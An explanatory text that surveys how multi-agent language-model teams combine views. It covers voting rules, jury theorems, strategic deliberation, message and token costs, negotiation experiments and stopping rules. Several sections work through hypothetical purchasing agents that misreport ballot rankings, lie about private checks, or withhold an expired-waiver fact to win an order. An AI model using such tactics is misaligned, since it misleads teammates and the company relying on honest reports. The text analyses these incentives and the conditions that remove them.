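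Besides their use of reasons, the two experiments differ in how far influence spread. Lorenz and colleagues' students influenced everyone whose answers the experimenters then combined. In Buenos Aires, the groups could not hear one another, so a group that reached a wrong answer through discussion did not affect the others, and its error could cancel out in the average. A team of software agents can copy this arrangement by holding several separate debates and voting on their results, as Yoa and colleagues did when they ran LASE five times on each problem. Agents that share a model would probably gain less than the people in Buenos Aires, because separate debates can still repeat a mistake that the model makes every time.

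## What changes when teammates want different outcomes

Nearly all the people and models in these debates were trying to find the right answer. Now suppose the five purchasing agents serve different departments. Agents 1, 2 and 3 buy for finance, which wants a low price. Agents 4 and 5 buy for the factory, which needs fast delivery but pays part of the bill. Supplier A is the cheapest and slowest, C is the most expensive and fastest, and B is in between. The finance agents rank the suppliers A, B, C, and the factory agents rank them B, C, A.

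The ballots are the same as before, but no further evidence would bring the agents to agree. Either side may now do better by misreporting its ranking on the ballot or by leaving something out of its argument.

### Tactical ballots

If every agent votes honestly under the Borda count, B wins the order by 7 points to 6. Agents 1 and 2 can change the result by ranking B last, even though they think C is worse.

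| Ballots | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | 6 | 7 | 2 | B |
| Agent 1 ranks B last | 6 | 6 | 3 | A and B tie |
| Agents 1 and 2 rank B last | 6 | 5 | 4 | A |
| Agents 1, 2 and 3 rank B last | 6 | 4 | 5 | A |
| The same, and agents 4 and 5 rank C first | 6 | 2 | 7 | C |

In the last row, agents 4 and 5 anticipate the trick. They prefer C to A, so they put C first, and C wins. All five agents actually prefer B to C, so tactical voting on both sides gives everyone a worse supplier than honest voting would have.

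Changing the voting rule cannot remove the problem altogether, as the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved in the 1970s. Their theorem covers any rule that picks a single winner from the agents' rankings without using chance and allows at least three options to win. Under any such rule, either the same agent's favourite always wins, or an agent can sometimes get a better result by misreporting its ranking. Gibbard also proved a more general theorem that covers grades and scores.

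The theorem guarantees only that some set of ballots gives an agent a chance to gain by misreporting its preferences. The supplier ballots offer no such chance under plurality rule, since A wins 3 to 2 and agents 4 and 5 can't help B by voting for anything else. An agent also has to predict the other ballots. Agents 1 and 2 gain by ranking B last only because B would otherwise win and C is too far behind to overtake A. Secret ballots make such predictions harder, but this protection may be weak among copies of one language model, because each copy can guess the others' votes by considering how it would vote in their place.

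An agent that knows which option it wants can't gain by voting against it in a majority vote between two options. If agent 4 prefers B to A, a vote for A either changes nothing or gives the order to A, and there is no third option it could help beat A.

Teams often narrow a longer list through a series of two-way votes, which can make tactical voting worthwhile again. Suppose agent X ranks the options A, B, C, agent Y ranks them B, C, A, and agent Z ranks them C, A, B. The team votes on A against B, then on the winner against C. If everyone votes honestly, A beats B and then loses to C, which X ranks last. If X instead votes for B in the first round, B wins that round and then beats C, so X gets its second choice. Whoever sets the order of the votes has even more power, because with these rankings and honest voting, the option that enters last wins.

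### Voting against one's own evidence

Even with two options, agents may have reason to vote tactically if the right choice depends on evidence spread among them. Suppose five agents must decide whether to approve a new supplier, which is equally likely to be sound or unsound. Each agent privately runs a check that is right 70% of the time. All five think approving an unsound supplier and rejecting a sound one are equally bad. The company approves the supplier only if all five vote yes.

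An agent's vote affects the result only when its four teammates have all voted yes. If they voted as their checks suggested and the agent's own check came out badly, four of the five checks favour the supplier, which is then 93% likely to be sound. The agent should therefore vote yes, against its own evidence.

But every agent can reason this way, and if they all voted yes regardless of their checks, their votes would carry no information. In equilibrium, an agent with a bad check votes yes 58% of the time. At that rate, four yes votes from teammates exactly offset one bad check.

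| Rule and behaviour | Approves an unsound supplier | Rejects a sound one |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity, honest votes | 0.2% | 83.2% |
| Unanimity, tactical votes | 17.8% | 48.8% |
| Majority, honest votes | 16.3% | 16.3% |

People usually defend unanimity as a safeguard against approving something bad, and the first row supports this. Once the agents vote tactically, however, unanimity produces more of both kinds of error than a majority vote, under which honest voting is the best policy here. Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer made this argument about juries in 1998, concluding that unanimous juries can convict more innocent defendants and acquit more guilty ones than juries under many other rules.

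Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000) tested the prediction on groups of three and six people in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*. Under unanimity, a large share of participants voted for the equivalent of a conviction even when their own information pointed to innocence, roughly as the theory predicts. The theory predicted the groups' decisions less accurately.

### Honest talk between teammates with different standards

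Agents that compare their checks before voting no longer need to guess what their teammates saw. Coughlan (2000, *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts*) added communication to the jury model and found that honest voting is then an equilibrium under fairly general conditions, so no juror gains by being the only one to do otherwise. Coughlan concluded that unanimity then avoids errors better than any alternative.

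In Coughlan's version of discussion, the jurors hold a straw poll before the real vote. This works if they would all draw the same conclusion from the same evidence, because a juror who lied would only mislead people who want the same verdict.

Agents stop being honest with each other when they know they apply different standards. *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty and Voting Rules* (Austen-Smith and Feddersen, 2005) explains why with a jury of three, and the same example works for three agents deciding whether to approve a supplier. Two cautious agents want to approve it only if all three checks are good, and one bold agent wants to approve it if at least one is.

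When the bold agent's check is bad, its report matters only if both cautious agents had good checks. In that case, they will reject the supplier if it tells the truth and approve if it claims a good check. The bold agent wants approval when two of the three checks are good, so it lies, and its teammates have no reason to believe its reports. Majority rule doesn't help, because the cautious agents are the majority.

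Austen-Smith and Feddersen then show that honesty can survive under majority rule if the agents don't know one another's standards. Suppose each agent knows only that a teammate is equally likely to be cautious or bold. A bold agent with a bad check can change the result by lying in just two situations:

- Both teammates are cautious and had good checks. This has a probability of about 5%, and lying gets the bold agent the approval it wants.
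- Both teammates are bold and had bad checks. This has a probability of about 9%, and lying makes them approve a supplier that failed all three checks, which even a bold agent opposes.

The lie does harm more often than good, so the agent tells the truth. If q is the probability that a teammate is cautious and p is the accuracy of each check, a bold agent is honest when

$$\left(\frac{1-q}{q}\right)^2 \ge \frac{p(1-p)}{p^3+(1-p)^3}$$

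A cautious agent tempted to hide a good check faces the same condition with q and 1−q swapped. Both kinds of agent are honest if q is between 43% and 57% when checks are 70% accurate, or between 36% and 64% when checks are 80% accurate. More accurate checks widen the range because an agent with a bad check can be more confident that its teammates also had bad checks, in which case lying backfires.

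Under unanimity, lying no longer carries this risk. An agent that has talked its teammates into approving the supplier can still vote no if it learns that their checks were bad too. Austen-Smith and Feddersen prove that, for a wide class of cases, full honesty under unanimity is possible only if everyone knows that the members would always agree given the same evidence.

They also point out that asking members to declare their interests before a debate can make the members less honest about the facts. Teams of language models often make interests public by giving each agent a known role, as the clinic team did. But if the roles were hidden, teammates could no longer tell whose arguments to discount.

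Teammates who want different outcomes share information honestly only under narrow conditions. *Communication compatible voting rules* (2013) studies groups whose members have unrelated private preferences, and finds that full information sharing is possible only when those preferences differ very little. In *Deliberation and Voting*, Odora considers voters who agree on the best candidate in some circumstances and split along ideological lines in others. Once a group of such voters is large enough, truthful communication is not an equilibrium under any voting rule. Honest discussion is therefore most likely in small teams whose members have similar interests.

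### When the voting rule stops mattering

Discussion can also make the choice of voting rule less important. *Deliberative Voting* (Gerardi and Yariv, 2006) lets agents talk freely before voting and compares rules by the outcomes each allows in equilibrium. With two options, every rule that requires at least two votes but not unanimity allows the same outcomes.

The proof shows how a team can reach the same decisions after switching from one voting rule to another. The agents report their information, work out which decision it leads to under the old rule, and all vote for that decision under the new one. No agent gains by voting differently, because one dissenter can't change the result, and none has a new reason to lie, because each report affects the decision just as it did before. The argument fails under unanimity, because a single dissenter can block a decision. Unanimity therefore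 allows only some of the outcomes that the other rules allow.

Gerardi and Yariv illustrate the result with four jurors, each of whom sees a clue that is right 75% of the time. Jurors 1 and 2 want to convict if the chance of guilt is above 40%, and jurors 3 and 4 want to convict if it is above 60%. If two votes are enough to convict, the jurors can follow the policy "convict if at least two of the first three jurors saw evidence of guilt" without any discussion. The first three vote according to their clues, and juror 4 always votes to acquit.

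If conviction takes three votes, the policy requires juror 4 to always vote to convict. But juror 4's vote matters only when exactly two of the others saw evidence of guilt. If its own clue points to innocence, the clues are then split two to two and the chance of guilt is 50%, which is below juror 4's standard. Juror 4 would therefore vote to acquit, and the policy would fail. With discussion, the jurors can pool the first three clues and then all vote the same way. When juror 4 learns that at least two of those three clues point to guilt, the chance of guilt is 64% even if its own clue points to innocence, so it is willing to convict.

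With four or more voters, the result extends to choices between many options, and covers plurality, the Borda count, instant-runoff voting and rules that look for a head-to-head winner. All these rules allow the same range of outcomes, but a team may still reach different decisions under different rules, because the outcome depends on how the discussion goes. If a team can talk only in a fixed format, the range may differ between rules.

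Gerardi and Yariv also describe a case in which the equivalence depends on jurors voting against their own wishes. None of the twelve jurors has private information, and nine want to acquit while three want to convict. Everyone voting to convict is an equilibrium, because no juror can change the verdict alone. If jurors refuse to cast ballots that could only work against their own wishes, discussion has no effect, and the defendant is convicted if three votes are enough and acquitted if conviction takes four or more. Gerardi and Yariv prove that the equivalence holds without such ballots if other people's information could persuade any juror either way and each juror's own information sometimes matters.

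Agents 1 to 5 fail this test if their departments would want the same outcomes whatever the facts. The choice of voting rule still matters in that case, because honest ballots give the order to A under plurality and to B under the Borda count.

### Winning by hiding a fact

An agent can also steer a discussion without saying anything false. Suppose agent 1 wants the order to go to A, and the team accepts whatever Dung's grounded extension accepts. Four arguments bear on the choice:

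- **a1**, known only to agent 1: A's waiver of delivery charges on large orders expired last month.
- **a2**, from agent 2: A waives delivery charges on large orders, and this order is large.
- **a3**, from agent 4: A's quote leaves out delivery charges, so A isn't the cheapest.
- **a4**, from agent 1: choose A, because it is the cheapest.

Each argument attacks the next one in the list. If agent 1 puts forward both of its arguments, nothing attacks a1, so a1 stands and defeats a2. Then a3 stands and defeats the case for A. If agent 1 withholds a1, the expired waiver, then a2 stands, a3 falls, and the team chooses A. Everything agent 1 told the team was sincere, but the company will pay a delivery charge it didn't expect.

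This example's structure comes from Rahwan, Larson and Tohmé's *A Characterisation of Strategy-Proofness for Grounded Argumentation Semantics*. They analyze an argument protocol as economists analyze an auction, looking for rules under which every participant does best by disclosing everything. In their model, each agent wants the team to accept one particular argument, and an outside checker prevents agents from inventing arguments.

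They prove that agents never gain by hiding arguments if no agent holds an argument that undermines its own main argument, directly or through a chain of attacks. A chain undermines the argument at its end if it has an odd number of attacks. The chain from a1 to a4 has three, so agent 1 holds an argument that undermines its own main argument, which gives it a reason to hide something.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose agent 1 also has a letter in which A confirms that the quote includes delivery. The letter alone defeats a3, so agent 1 wins with or without the expired waiver and gains nothing by hiding it.

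An agent's goals also affect whether it hides anything. An earlier paper, *Mechanism Design for Abstract Argumentation* (Rahwan and Larson, 2008), assumed that each agent wants the team to accept as many of its arguments as possible. Under that assumption, agent 1 would have no motive to hide the expired waiver, because the team accepts exactly one of its two arguments either way. Rahwan and colleagues consider such preferences rare in practice, which seems right, since a purchasing agent cares about who gets the order, not how many of its arguments the team accepts.

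The result gives a team limited help in deciding whether to trust a discussion. The team cannot check the condition from the arguments it has heard, because agent 1 has withheld the one that would reveal the conflict. Giving a second agent access to A's current terms would be a more practical safeguard, since agent 1 could no longer control whether the expiry comes up. The condition also does not protect a team whose agents can invent evidence. Without the outside checker, agent 1 could make up the letter from A.

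Working out which arguments to hide also gets harder as a dispute grows. Maher (2016), in *Resistance to Corruption of Strategic Argumentation*, finds that disputes judged by the grounded extension resist collusion and espionage in much the same sense as some voting rules resist manipulation. For voting rules, this means a profitable way to cheat may exist but is hard to compute. This difficulty offers little protection in a chain of four arguments, where agent 1 can easily see which one to leave out.

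### Can discussion make preferences easier to combine?

So far, the agents' preferences have stayed fixed while they talked, but some advocates of deliberation expect talking to change them. *Deliberation and Voting Rules* quotes the philosopher Jon Elster's summary of the most optimistic view, in which "a rational discussion would tend to produce unanimous preferences" and nobody would need to vote.

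Agents that still want different things may at least come to see the choice in the same terms. All five purchasing agents might agree that they are trading price against speed, with A at one end, C at the other and B in the middle, but disagree about how much speed is worth. Their rankings would then be single-peaked along this scale. With three options, rankings can be single-peaked only if there is an option that nobody ranks last, which here is B.

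Besides preventing majority cycles, single-peaked preferences allow a vote in which no agent gains by misstating its first choice. The team lines up the agents' first choices along the scale, here A, A, A, B, B, and takes the middle one, which is A. Agents 4 and 5 want a faster supplier, but if they claim to want C, the middle choice is still A. An agent can move the middle choice only by claiming a favourite on the opposite side of it from its real one, which moves the result away from what the agent wants.

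The same rule works for scores. Suppose three agents rate the importance of patients' waiting time at 3, 5 and 7, so the average and the middle score are both 5. If the third agent exaggerates and says 9, the average rises to 5.7, but the middle score stays at 5. Sanchez-Anguix and colleagues worry about this kind of exaggeration when a mediator adds up teammates' preferences.

When agents agree on the scale, some tactical ballots are also easier to spot. In the Borda manipulation, agents 1 and 2 ranked the suppliers A, C, B. An agent that cares about price and accepts the scale has no honest reason to rank B, the middle supplier, last.

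The deliberative polls that Karanikolas and colleagues cite give the modest hope some support. But the participants were members of the public discussing public issues. Teammates who stand to win or lose from the decision may be less willing to agree on a common scale, especially if they can see which scale favours them.

Language-model agents may converge too much, as the clinic's agents sometimes did. Their preferences are then easy to combine, but some interests go unrepresented. To agree on a common scale without losing those interests, a team could discuss only the scale and the facts, collect each agent's position privately, and take the median.

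## What each method costs, and which to use against a deadline

A team that talks before collecting its members' positions gains information but uses more messages, computing and time. These grow at different rates. An arrangement that suits five agents can use far too many resources with twenty, and one that uses little computing can still miss a deadline.

### Counting the messages

When five agents vote, each sends one ballot to whoever counts the votes, so the vote takes 5 messages. In an all-to-all round of discussion, each agent sends its argument to the other four, which takes 20 messages, and three rounds take 60. With n agents and R rounds, the vote takes n messages and the discussion takes Rn(n−1). With twenty agents, the vote takes 20 messages and three rounds of discussion take 1,140.

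A team can send fewer messages by routing them through a leader. In a team of five, the other four agents send their arguments to the leader, who replies to each of them, so a round takes 8 messages and three rounds take 24. In a team of twenty, three rounds take 114. The team then depends on the leader to pass on what matters.

Agents can vote simultaneously, so a vote among twenty uses more computing than a vote among five but takes little more time. Rounds of discussion have to follow one another, because each reply depends on the messages before it. If an agent needs a minute to read and answer, a vote takes about one minute, while three rounds and a final vote take at least four. A team with a close deadline and spare computing should therefore add voters before it adds rounds, as long as the new voters don't just repeat the existing ones' mistakes.

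### The length of a ballot

Voting rules also differ in how much information each agent must send. In *Communication Complexity of Common Voting Rules*, Conitzer and Sandholm (2004) compared eleven rules by the number of bits voters must send in the worst case, using the most efficient procedure that always finds the winner. Plurality needs the fewest bits, and only Copeland and ranked pairs need more than Borda.

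With n voters and m options, the number of bits voters send under plurality grows in proportion to n log m, because naming one option takes about log₂ m bits. Under Borda it grows in proportion to nm log m, because in the worst case voters have to send their full rankings. If five agents choose among 20 suppliers, naming a favourite takes each agent 5 bits, or 25 for the team, while sending a full ranking takes 62 bits, or 310 for the team.

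For agents that exchange text, this difference hardly matters. A 200-word argument is nearly 10,000 bits, about thirty times as much as all five rankings. The bounds matter more when people fill in the ballots, because ranking 20 suppliers is tedious, or when a team has thousands of options, such as possible delivery schedules.

Some rules let a team ask for rankings only as it needs them. Instant-runoff voting repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first choices, so the counter can start by asking each voter for a favourite and, after each elimination, ask only that option's supporters for their next choice. The counter stops as soon as one option has more than half the votes. On the supplier ballots, that would happen after five messages, with A winning by three votes to two. In the worst case, the communication this procedure needs grows in proportion to n(log m)² for n voters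 and m options. De Panafieu, Durand and Lang (2026), in *The Communication Complexity of Instant-Runoff Voting*, proved that no procedure for this rule can have slower worst-case growth. If the voters' rankings are single-peaked, the communication needed grows only as fast as it does for plurality voting.

Conitzer and Sandholm suggested that voters might accept a slightly less representative rule that needs less communication when the issue is minor. Service and Adams (2012), in *Communication Complexity of Approximating Voting Rules*, think it more natural to keep the preferred rule and approximate it. In their version of the Borda count, each voter divides its ranking into equal segments and reports only which segment each option falls in. With 16 segments, this takes 4 bits per option and guarantees that the winner has at least 75% of the highest Borda score. For 1,000 options, each voter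 sends 4,000 bits instead of the roughly 8,530 needed for an exact ranking. For 20 options, each voter sends 80 bits, which is more than the 62 needed for an exact ranking.

### The cost of rereading

A language model keeps no memory between calls, so an agent must reread the question and any earlier messages it uses each time it replies. Suppose every message is 500 tokens long, and the agents discuss for three rounds and then vote. Each agent might read only the latest round before replying, or the whole record.

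| | Five agents | Twenty agents |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens written in three rounds | 7,500 | 30,000 |
| Tokens read, latest round only | 37,500 | 600,000 |
| Tokens read, whole record each time | 75,000 | 1,200,000 |

Even in a small team, agents end up reading more than they write. *Cross-Modal Memory Compression for Efficient Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) gives a general formula in which total token use, for a team that rereads everything, grows with the square of the number of agents and the square of the number of rounds. Doubling both multiplies token use by about sixteen. The paper also presents DebateOCR, which compresses the record into images and cuts token use by more than 90%.

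Measured token use is also high. On the hardest mathematics problems in Yoa and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.0 Flash used about 1,000 tokens per question alone, 7,400 for a vote of seven, and 20,300 for a two-round debate among three agents. The vote was right 56.7% of the time and the debate 56.0%. Their system, LASE, avoids most of the extra token use by calling in other agents only when its leader is uncertain.

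Colleagues' messages can also make an agent write more. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) finds that debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as having each agent recheck its own answer alone. On a set of hard arithmetic problems, Qwen agents read 18,240 tokens per problem when they received their colleagues' reasoning, but 13,410 when they received the same number of unrelated messages. The relevant messages led to longer replies, which the other agents then had to read. A single agent with ten times the usual allowance for checking its own work was at least comparable in accuracy to a full debate, and used far fewer tokens.

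Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, explain why discussion can lower accuracy when tokens are scarce. They consider agents with a fixed window that has to hold everything an agent reads and everything it writes. In a team of n agents, the room left for an agent's own reasoning is

$$g = W - q - c - (n-1)\,m$$

where W is the window, q the length of the question, c a fixed overhead and m the average length of a colleague's message. Suppose the window is 2,000 tokens, the question takes 200, the overhead 50 and each message 250. An agent working alone has 1,750 tokens for reasoning, an agent in a team of five has 750, and an agent in a team of seven has 250.

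Nguyen and colleagues found that accuracy is near zero when an agent has less room than a solution needs, rises steeply around that length, and then levels off. On one such curve, which levels off at 90% and reaches half that at 300 tokens, the three agents above would be right about 90%, 85% and 33% of the time. Adding two agents would turn a good team into one whose members are usually wrong. The theory therefore gives a best team size, which grows with the window. For Qwen2.5-7B on school mathematics, it was about five at one window size.

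One study compared debate with a vote among the same number of agents with the same size of context window, using five open models and four reasoning tasks. The vote matched or beat debate in 93% of 980 settings, and debate was significantly ahead in only 0.5%. The vote's advantage was largest with a small window and almost vanished with a large one. But all the agents saw the whole question. If another agent's message contained a fact the reader lacked, reading 250 tokens of it might help far more than using those tokens to reason alone.

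### Two agents, with and without arguments

These comparisons use language models and questions with known answers. Black and Bentley (2011) instead used simple simulated agents in *An empirical study of a deliberation dialogue system*, which let them vary the problem. Two agents share a goal and have to agree on an action. Each argument supports or opposes an action because it promotes or harms some value, such as punctuality or low cost, and each agent ranks the values in its own way. An agent finds an action agreeable if an argument for it survives in a version of Dung's attack graph, where an attack can fail if the agent ranks the attacking argument's value below that of the argument it attacks.

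The simulation gave each agent a random half of the arguments. In the dialogue, the agents take turns putting forward an argument, agreeing to an action or passing. It succeeds when both agree to the same action in consecutive moves and fails when both pass. In the comparison procedure, each agent lists the actions it already finds agreeable, and it succeeds if the lists overlap. Black and Bentley ran both procedures 1,000 times for each of about 1,800 combinations of the numbers of arguments, values and actions.

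Comparing lists failed to produce an agreement more than half of the time, whatever the combination, while up to 90% of dialogues succeeded. Dialogue reached agreement every time the lists overlapped. Black and Bentley scored each outcome 3 if both agents would still find it agreeable after seeing all the arguments, 2 if one would, 1 if neither would, and 0 if there was no agreement. Comparing lists scored higher than dialogue in fewer than 3% of runs. When the agents had only two actions to choose from, however, the two procedures tied more often than dialogue won, so arguing often did not improve the outcome.

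Black and Bentley did not compare dialogue with voting, which they left for later work. Much of dialogue's advantage came from runs in which the agents' lists didn't overlap and the other method scored 0. A vote with a tie-break would never have scored 0, because it always returns an action. With two agents, a vote between different favourites is just a coin toss. The results show that exchanging arguments helps two agents find something they can both accept, but not that it would beat a vote in a team of five.

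They also measured the length of the dialogues. It rose steeply with the number of arguments, exponentially in some settings, although the growth flattened when the agents had more values to appeal to. They conclude that if speed matters, such dialogues are most useful when there are few arguments, or when there are many values and actions. An agent with many arguments can therefore miss a deadline even when it has only one colleague to persuade.

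### Booking a hotel as a team

The closest test of decision methods against a deadline comes from negotiation. Sánchez-Anguix, Julián and colleagues (2016), in *Studying the Impact of Negotiation Environments on Negotiation Teams' Performance*, simulated groups of friends who want to book a week in a hotel in Rome. A software agent represents each friend. The team and the hotel exchange offers on the price, the cancellation fee, the payment date and the discount at the bar. All the friends want lower prices and bigger discounts, but they differ in how much they care about each term. They used four ways of deciding what to offer and what to accept:

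- **Representative.** One agent negotiates according to its own preferences and doesn't consult the others.
- **Majority voting.** Each agent proposes an offer to a mediator, and all the agents mark which of the proposals they would accept. The proposal with the most approvals goes to the hotel, and the team accepts a hotel offer if more than half approve.
- **Borda voting.** The agents rank the proposals, and the Borda winner goes to the hotel. The team accepts a hotel offer only if everyone does.
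- **Mediated unanimity.** The mediator builds the offer one term at a time, beginning with the terms that seem to matter least to the hotel. Each agent states the value it needs, the mediator takes the most demanding one, and agents that are satisfied drop out. The mediator sets any remaining terms to suit the hotel. The team accepts a hotel offer only if everyone does.

Under either voting method, each agent in a team of four sends three messages per round (a proposal, a vote on the proposals and a reply to the hotel's offer), so the team sends 12. Under mediated unanimity, each agent sends up to two messages for each of the four terms plus its reply, so the team sends up to 36.

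The table shows results for teams of four with very different preferences, negotiating with a hotel that concedes little at first and more as its deadline approaches. Scores run from 0 to 1, and a failed negotiation counts as 0. Both sides' deadlines fell in the same range, either 5 to 10 rounds or 30 to 60.

| Method | Short deadline: worst-off member | Short deadline: average member | Long deadline: worst-off member | Long deadline: average member |
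|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representative | 0.115 | 0.421 | 0.118 | 0.454 |
| Majority voting | 0.295 | 0.526 | 0.283 | 0.573 |
| Borda voting | 0.341 | 0.526 | 0.373 | 0.562 |
| Mediated unanimity | 0.348 | 0.584 | 0.489 | 0.724 |

With a short deadline, unanimity and Borda voting did about equally well for the worst-off member (0.348 and 0.341). With a long deadline, unanimity did much better (0.489 against 0.373). The extra time helped unanimity most because the mediator has to learn what the hotel cares about by watching its concessions during the first quarter of the team's deadline. That quarter covers only one or two offers when the deadline is 5 to 10 rounds, but 7 to 15 offers when it is 30 to 60.

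This advantage disappeared when the hotel conceded quickly. The mediator then found it harder to tell which terms mattered to the hotel, and under a long deadline Borda voting did slightly better for the worst-off member, at 0.650 to 0.627. If the friends also had very similar preferences, a single representative got the worst-off member about as good a deal as any other method did, in about 9 rounds compared with 20 for unanimity.

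The results changed again when the team had a short deadline and the hotel had a long one. The hotel conceded slowly, and teams with very different preferences failed to reach a deal in 26% of negotiations when they used a representative, 33% with majority voting, 46% with unanimity and 48% with Borda voting. Using a representative gave the best average score, but it was only 0.170, and the worst-off member got almost nothing under any method. Sánchez-Anguix and colleagues suggest that a team in this position may do better to look for another hotel.

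These results fit the general advice to vote when time is short and use a more demanding method when it isn't, but the experiments didn't test argument. In Sanchez-Anguix, Aydoğan and colleagues (2016), *Intra-Team Strategies for Teams Negotiating Against Competitor, Matchers, and Conceders*, agents tell the mediator which value they want and whether they accept the partial offer, but they give no reasons and their preferences don't change. The experiments show that a method that gathers more information is worth using only when there is enough time, which is probably true of argument as well.

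### When another round is worth its cost

A team can decide how long to talk by comparing the likely benefit of the next round with its cost. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TUMIX*, state such a rule for language-model agents: stop when the expected gain in accuracy from another round is no larger than the round's cost, multiplied by a weight that converts cost into accuracy. In money, the team should hold another round only if

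$$\Delta \times V > c$$

where Δ is the expected rise in the probability of choosing correctly, V is the difference in value between a right and a wrong choice, and c is the cost of the round, including the delay.

Suppose that choosing the wrong supplier would cost the company €20,000, and each round of discussion delays the order at a cost of €600. The purchasing agents expect an immediate vote to be right 70% of the time and discussion to bring the following gains.

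| Round | Chance of a right choice, before and after | Value of the gain | Cost | Hold the round? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70%, 80% | €2,000 | €600 | Yes |
| 2 | 80%, 84% | €800 | €600 | Yes |
| 3 | 84%, 85% | €200 | €600 | No |

If the stake were €5,000, the first round would be worth €500 and the team should vote immediately. If a round cost only €100, all three rounds would be worth holding.

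Looking one round ahead can mislead a team when the benefit comes late. In the supplier case, the agents can settle the choice only after they have looked for the cause of A's delays. If the first round gained nothing and the second gained 14 points, the rule would stop the discussion before it started, although two rounds would be worth €2,800 and cost €1,200. The team should therefore ask whether any number of further rounds would be worth more in total than they cost.

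Δ is hard to estimate, but a vote gives a useful upper limit on it, because discussion can at most correct every mistake. The earlier five agents, which are each right 70% of the time and err independently, are an example.

| Vote | Chance that the majority is right | Value of a perfect discussion | Share of errors a €600 round must correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 98.6% | €290 | More than all of them |
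| 4 to 1 | 92.7% | €1,460 | 41% |
| 3 to 2 | 70.0% | €6,000 | 10% |

The last column shows the number of errors that discussion corrects minus the number of right answers it spoils. A unanimous team should order straight away, and a team split three to two should talk unless it expects discussion to achieve almost nothing. These figures depend on members making errors independently, so a team whose members have read different files, and may face a hidden profile, should rely instead on its record of how often past unanimous decisions turned out well, if it has one.

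Chen and colleagues ran 15 agents that used the same model but had different tools and instructions, and each agent read all the previous round's answers. On very hard academic questions, the agents' average accuracy rose over the first few rounds and then stopped rising. On graduate-level science questions, it rose in the second round and fell later. Meanwhile, the chance that at least one agent had the right answer declined steadily, because the agents converged on one answer, whether right or wrong.

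One system asks a language model after each round whether to stop, with a minimum of two rounds, and then takes a majority vote. This kept accuracy nearly the same at 49% of the cost. Stopping when the majority answer stayed the same for two rounds did worse, as did stopping based on the model's stated confidence.

A fixed limit on the number of rounds may work just as well. In *Do We Need Complex Topology Control?* (2026), debates ran for up to 14 rounds, but average accuracy was close to its peak between rounds 2 and 5, and later rounds added tokens without any consistent gain. Agents that read the output of a few randomly chosen others and stopped after round 3 had the best average accuracy and used the fewest tokens. Adaptive stopping helped on some tasks but used more tokens. A team with no past data for estimating Δ could reasonably plan for two or three rounds.

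Other rules stop the discussion once the answer is safe enough. The method in *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (2026) compares the current debate with the most similar past ones to calculate a cautious estimate of the chance that its answer is right. The team acts when this estimate passes a threshold, such as 90%, and defers the decision if it never does.

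Such guarantees require many records. If 95 of 100 similar debates ended with the right answer, Hoeffding's inequality, the standard bound that the method uses, gives a lower estimate of only 83% at 95% confidence. With 950 right answers out of 1,000, the lower estimate rises to 91%. Checking after every round lowers these figures a little. The rule also ignores how much a delay matters, so it suits decisions in which a mistake is much worse than a wait.

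*Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) adapts a test by the statistician Abraham Wald that stops gathering evidence once there is enough to decide either way. The method relies on a judge that scores how close the agents are to consensus, so it detects agreement rather than correctness.

### Keeping a vote in reserve

The stopping rule assumes that every round finishes. A discussion may miss a fixed deadline and leave the team with no decision, which can be as bad as a wrong one. The team can avoid this by voting before the discussion and using that result if the discussion doesn't finish.

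Suppose again that a right choice is worth €20,000, a vote now is right 70% of the time, and one round of discussion costs €600 and raises the chance of a right choice to 80%. The round has an 80% chance of finishing before the deadline. If it doesn't finish and the team hasn't collected ballots, the order goes to nobody and is worth nothing.

| Plan | Chance of a right choice in time | Expected value after costs |
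|---|---|---|
| Vote now | 70% | €14,000 |
| Discuss, with no ballots in reserve | 64% | €12,200 |
| Discuss, with ballots in reserve | 78% | €15,000 |

The team should discuss if it has a reserve and vote now if it doesn't, because without one the risk of missing the deadline outweighs what it would learn. A reserve also makes the decision less sensitive to bad forecasts of how long a discussion will take, because discussion is then worthwhile if its chance of finishing is above 30%, rather than 91%.

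The team can collect new ballots after each round, so that its reserve vote reflects what the agents have learned so far. With five agents, this adds 5 messages to the 20 for the round itself. The team should also keep the first ballots, and fall back on them if its past discussions have tended to turn right answers into wrong ones.
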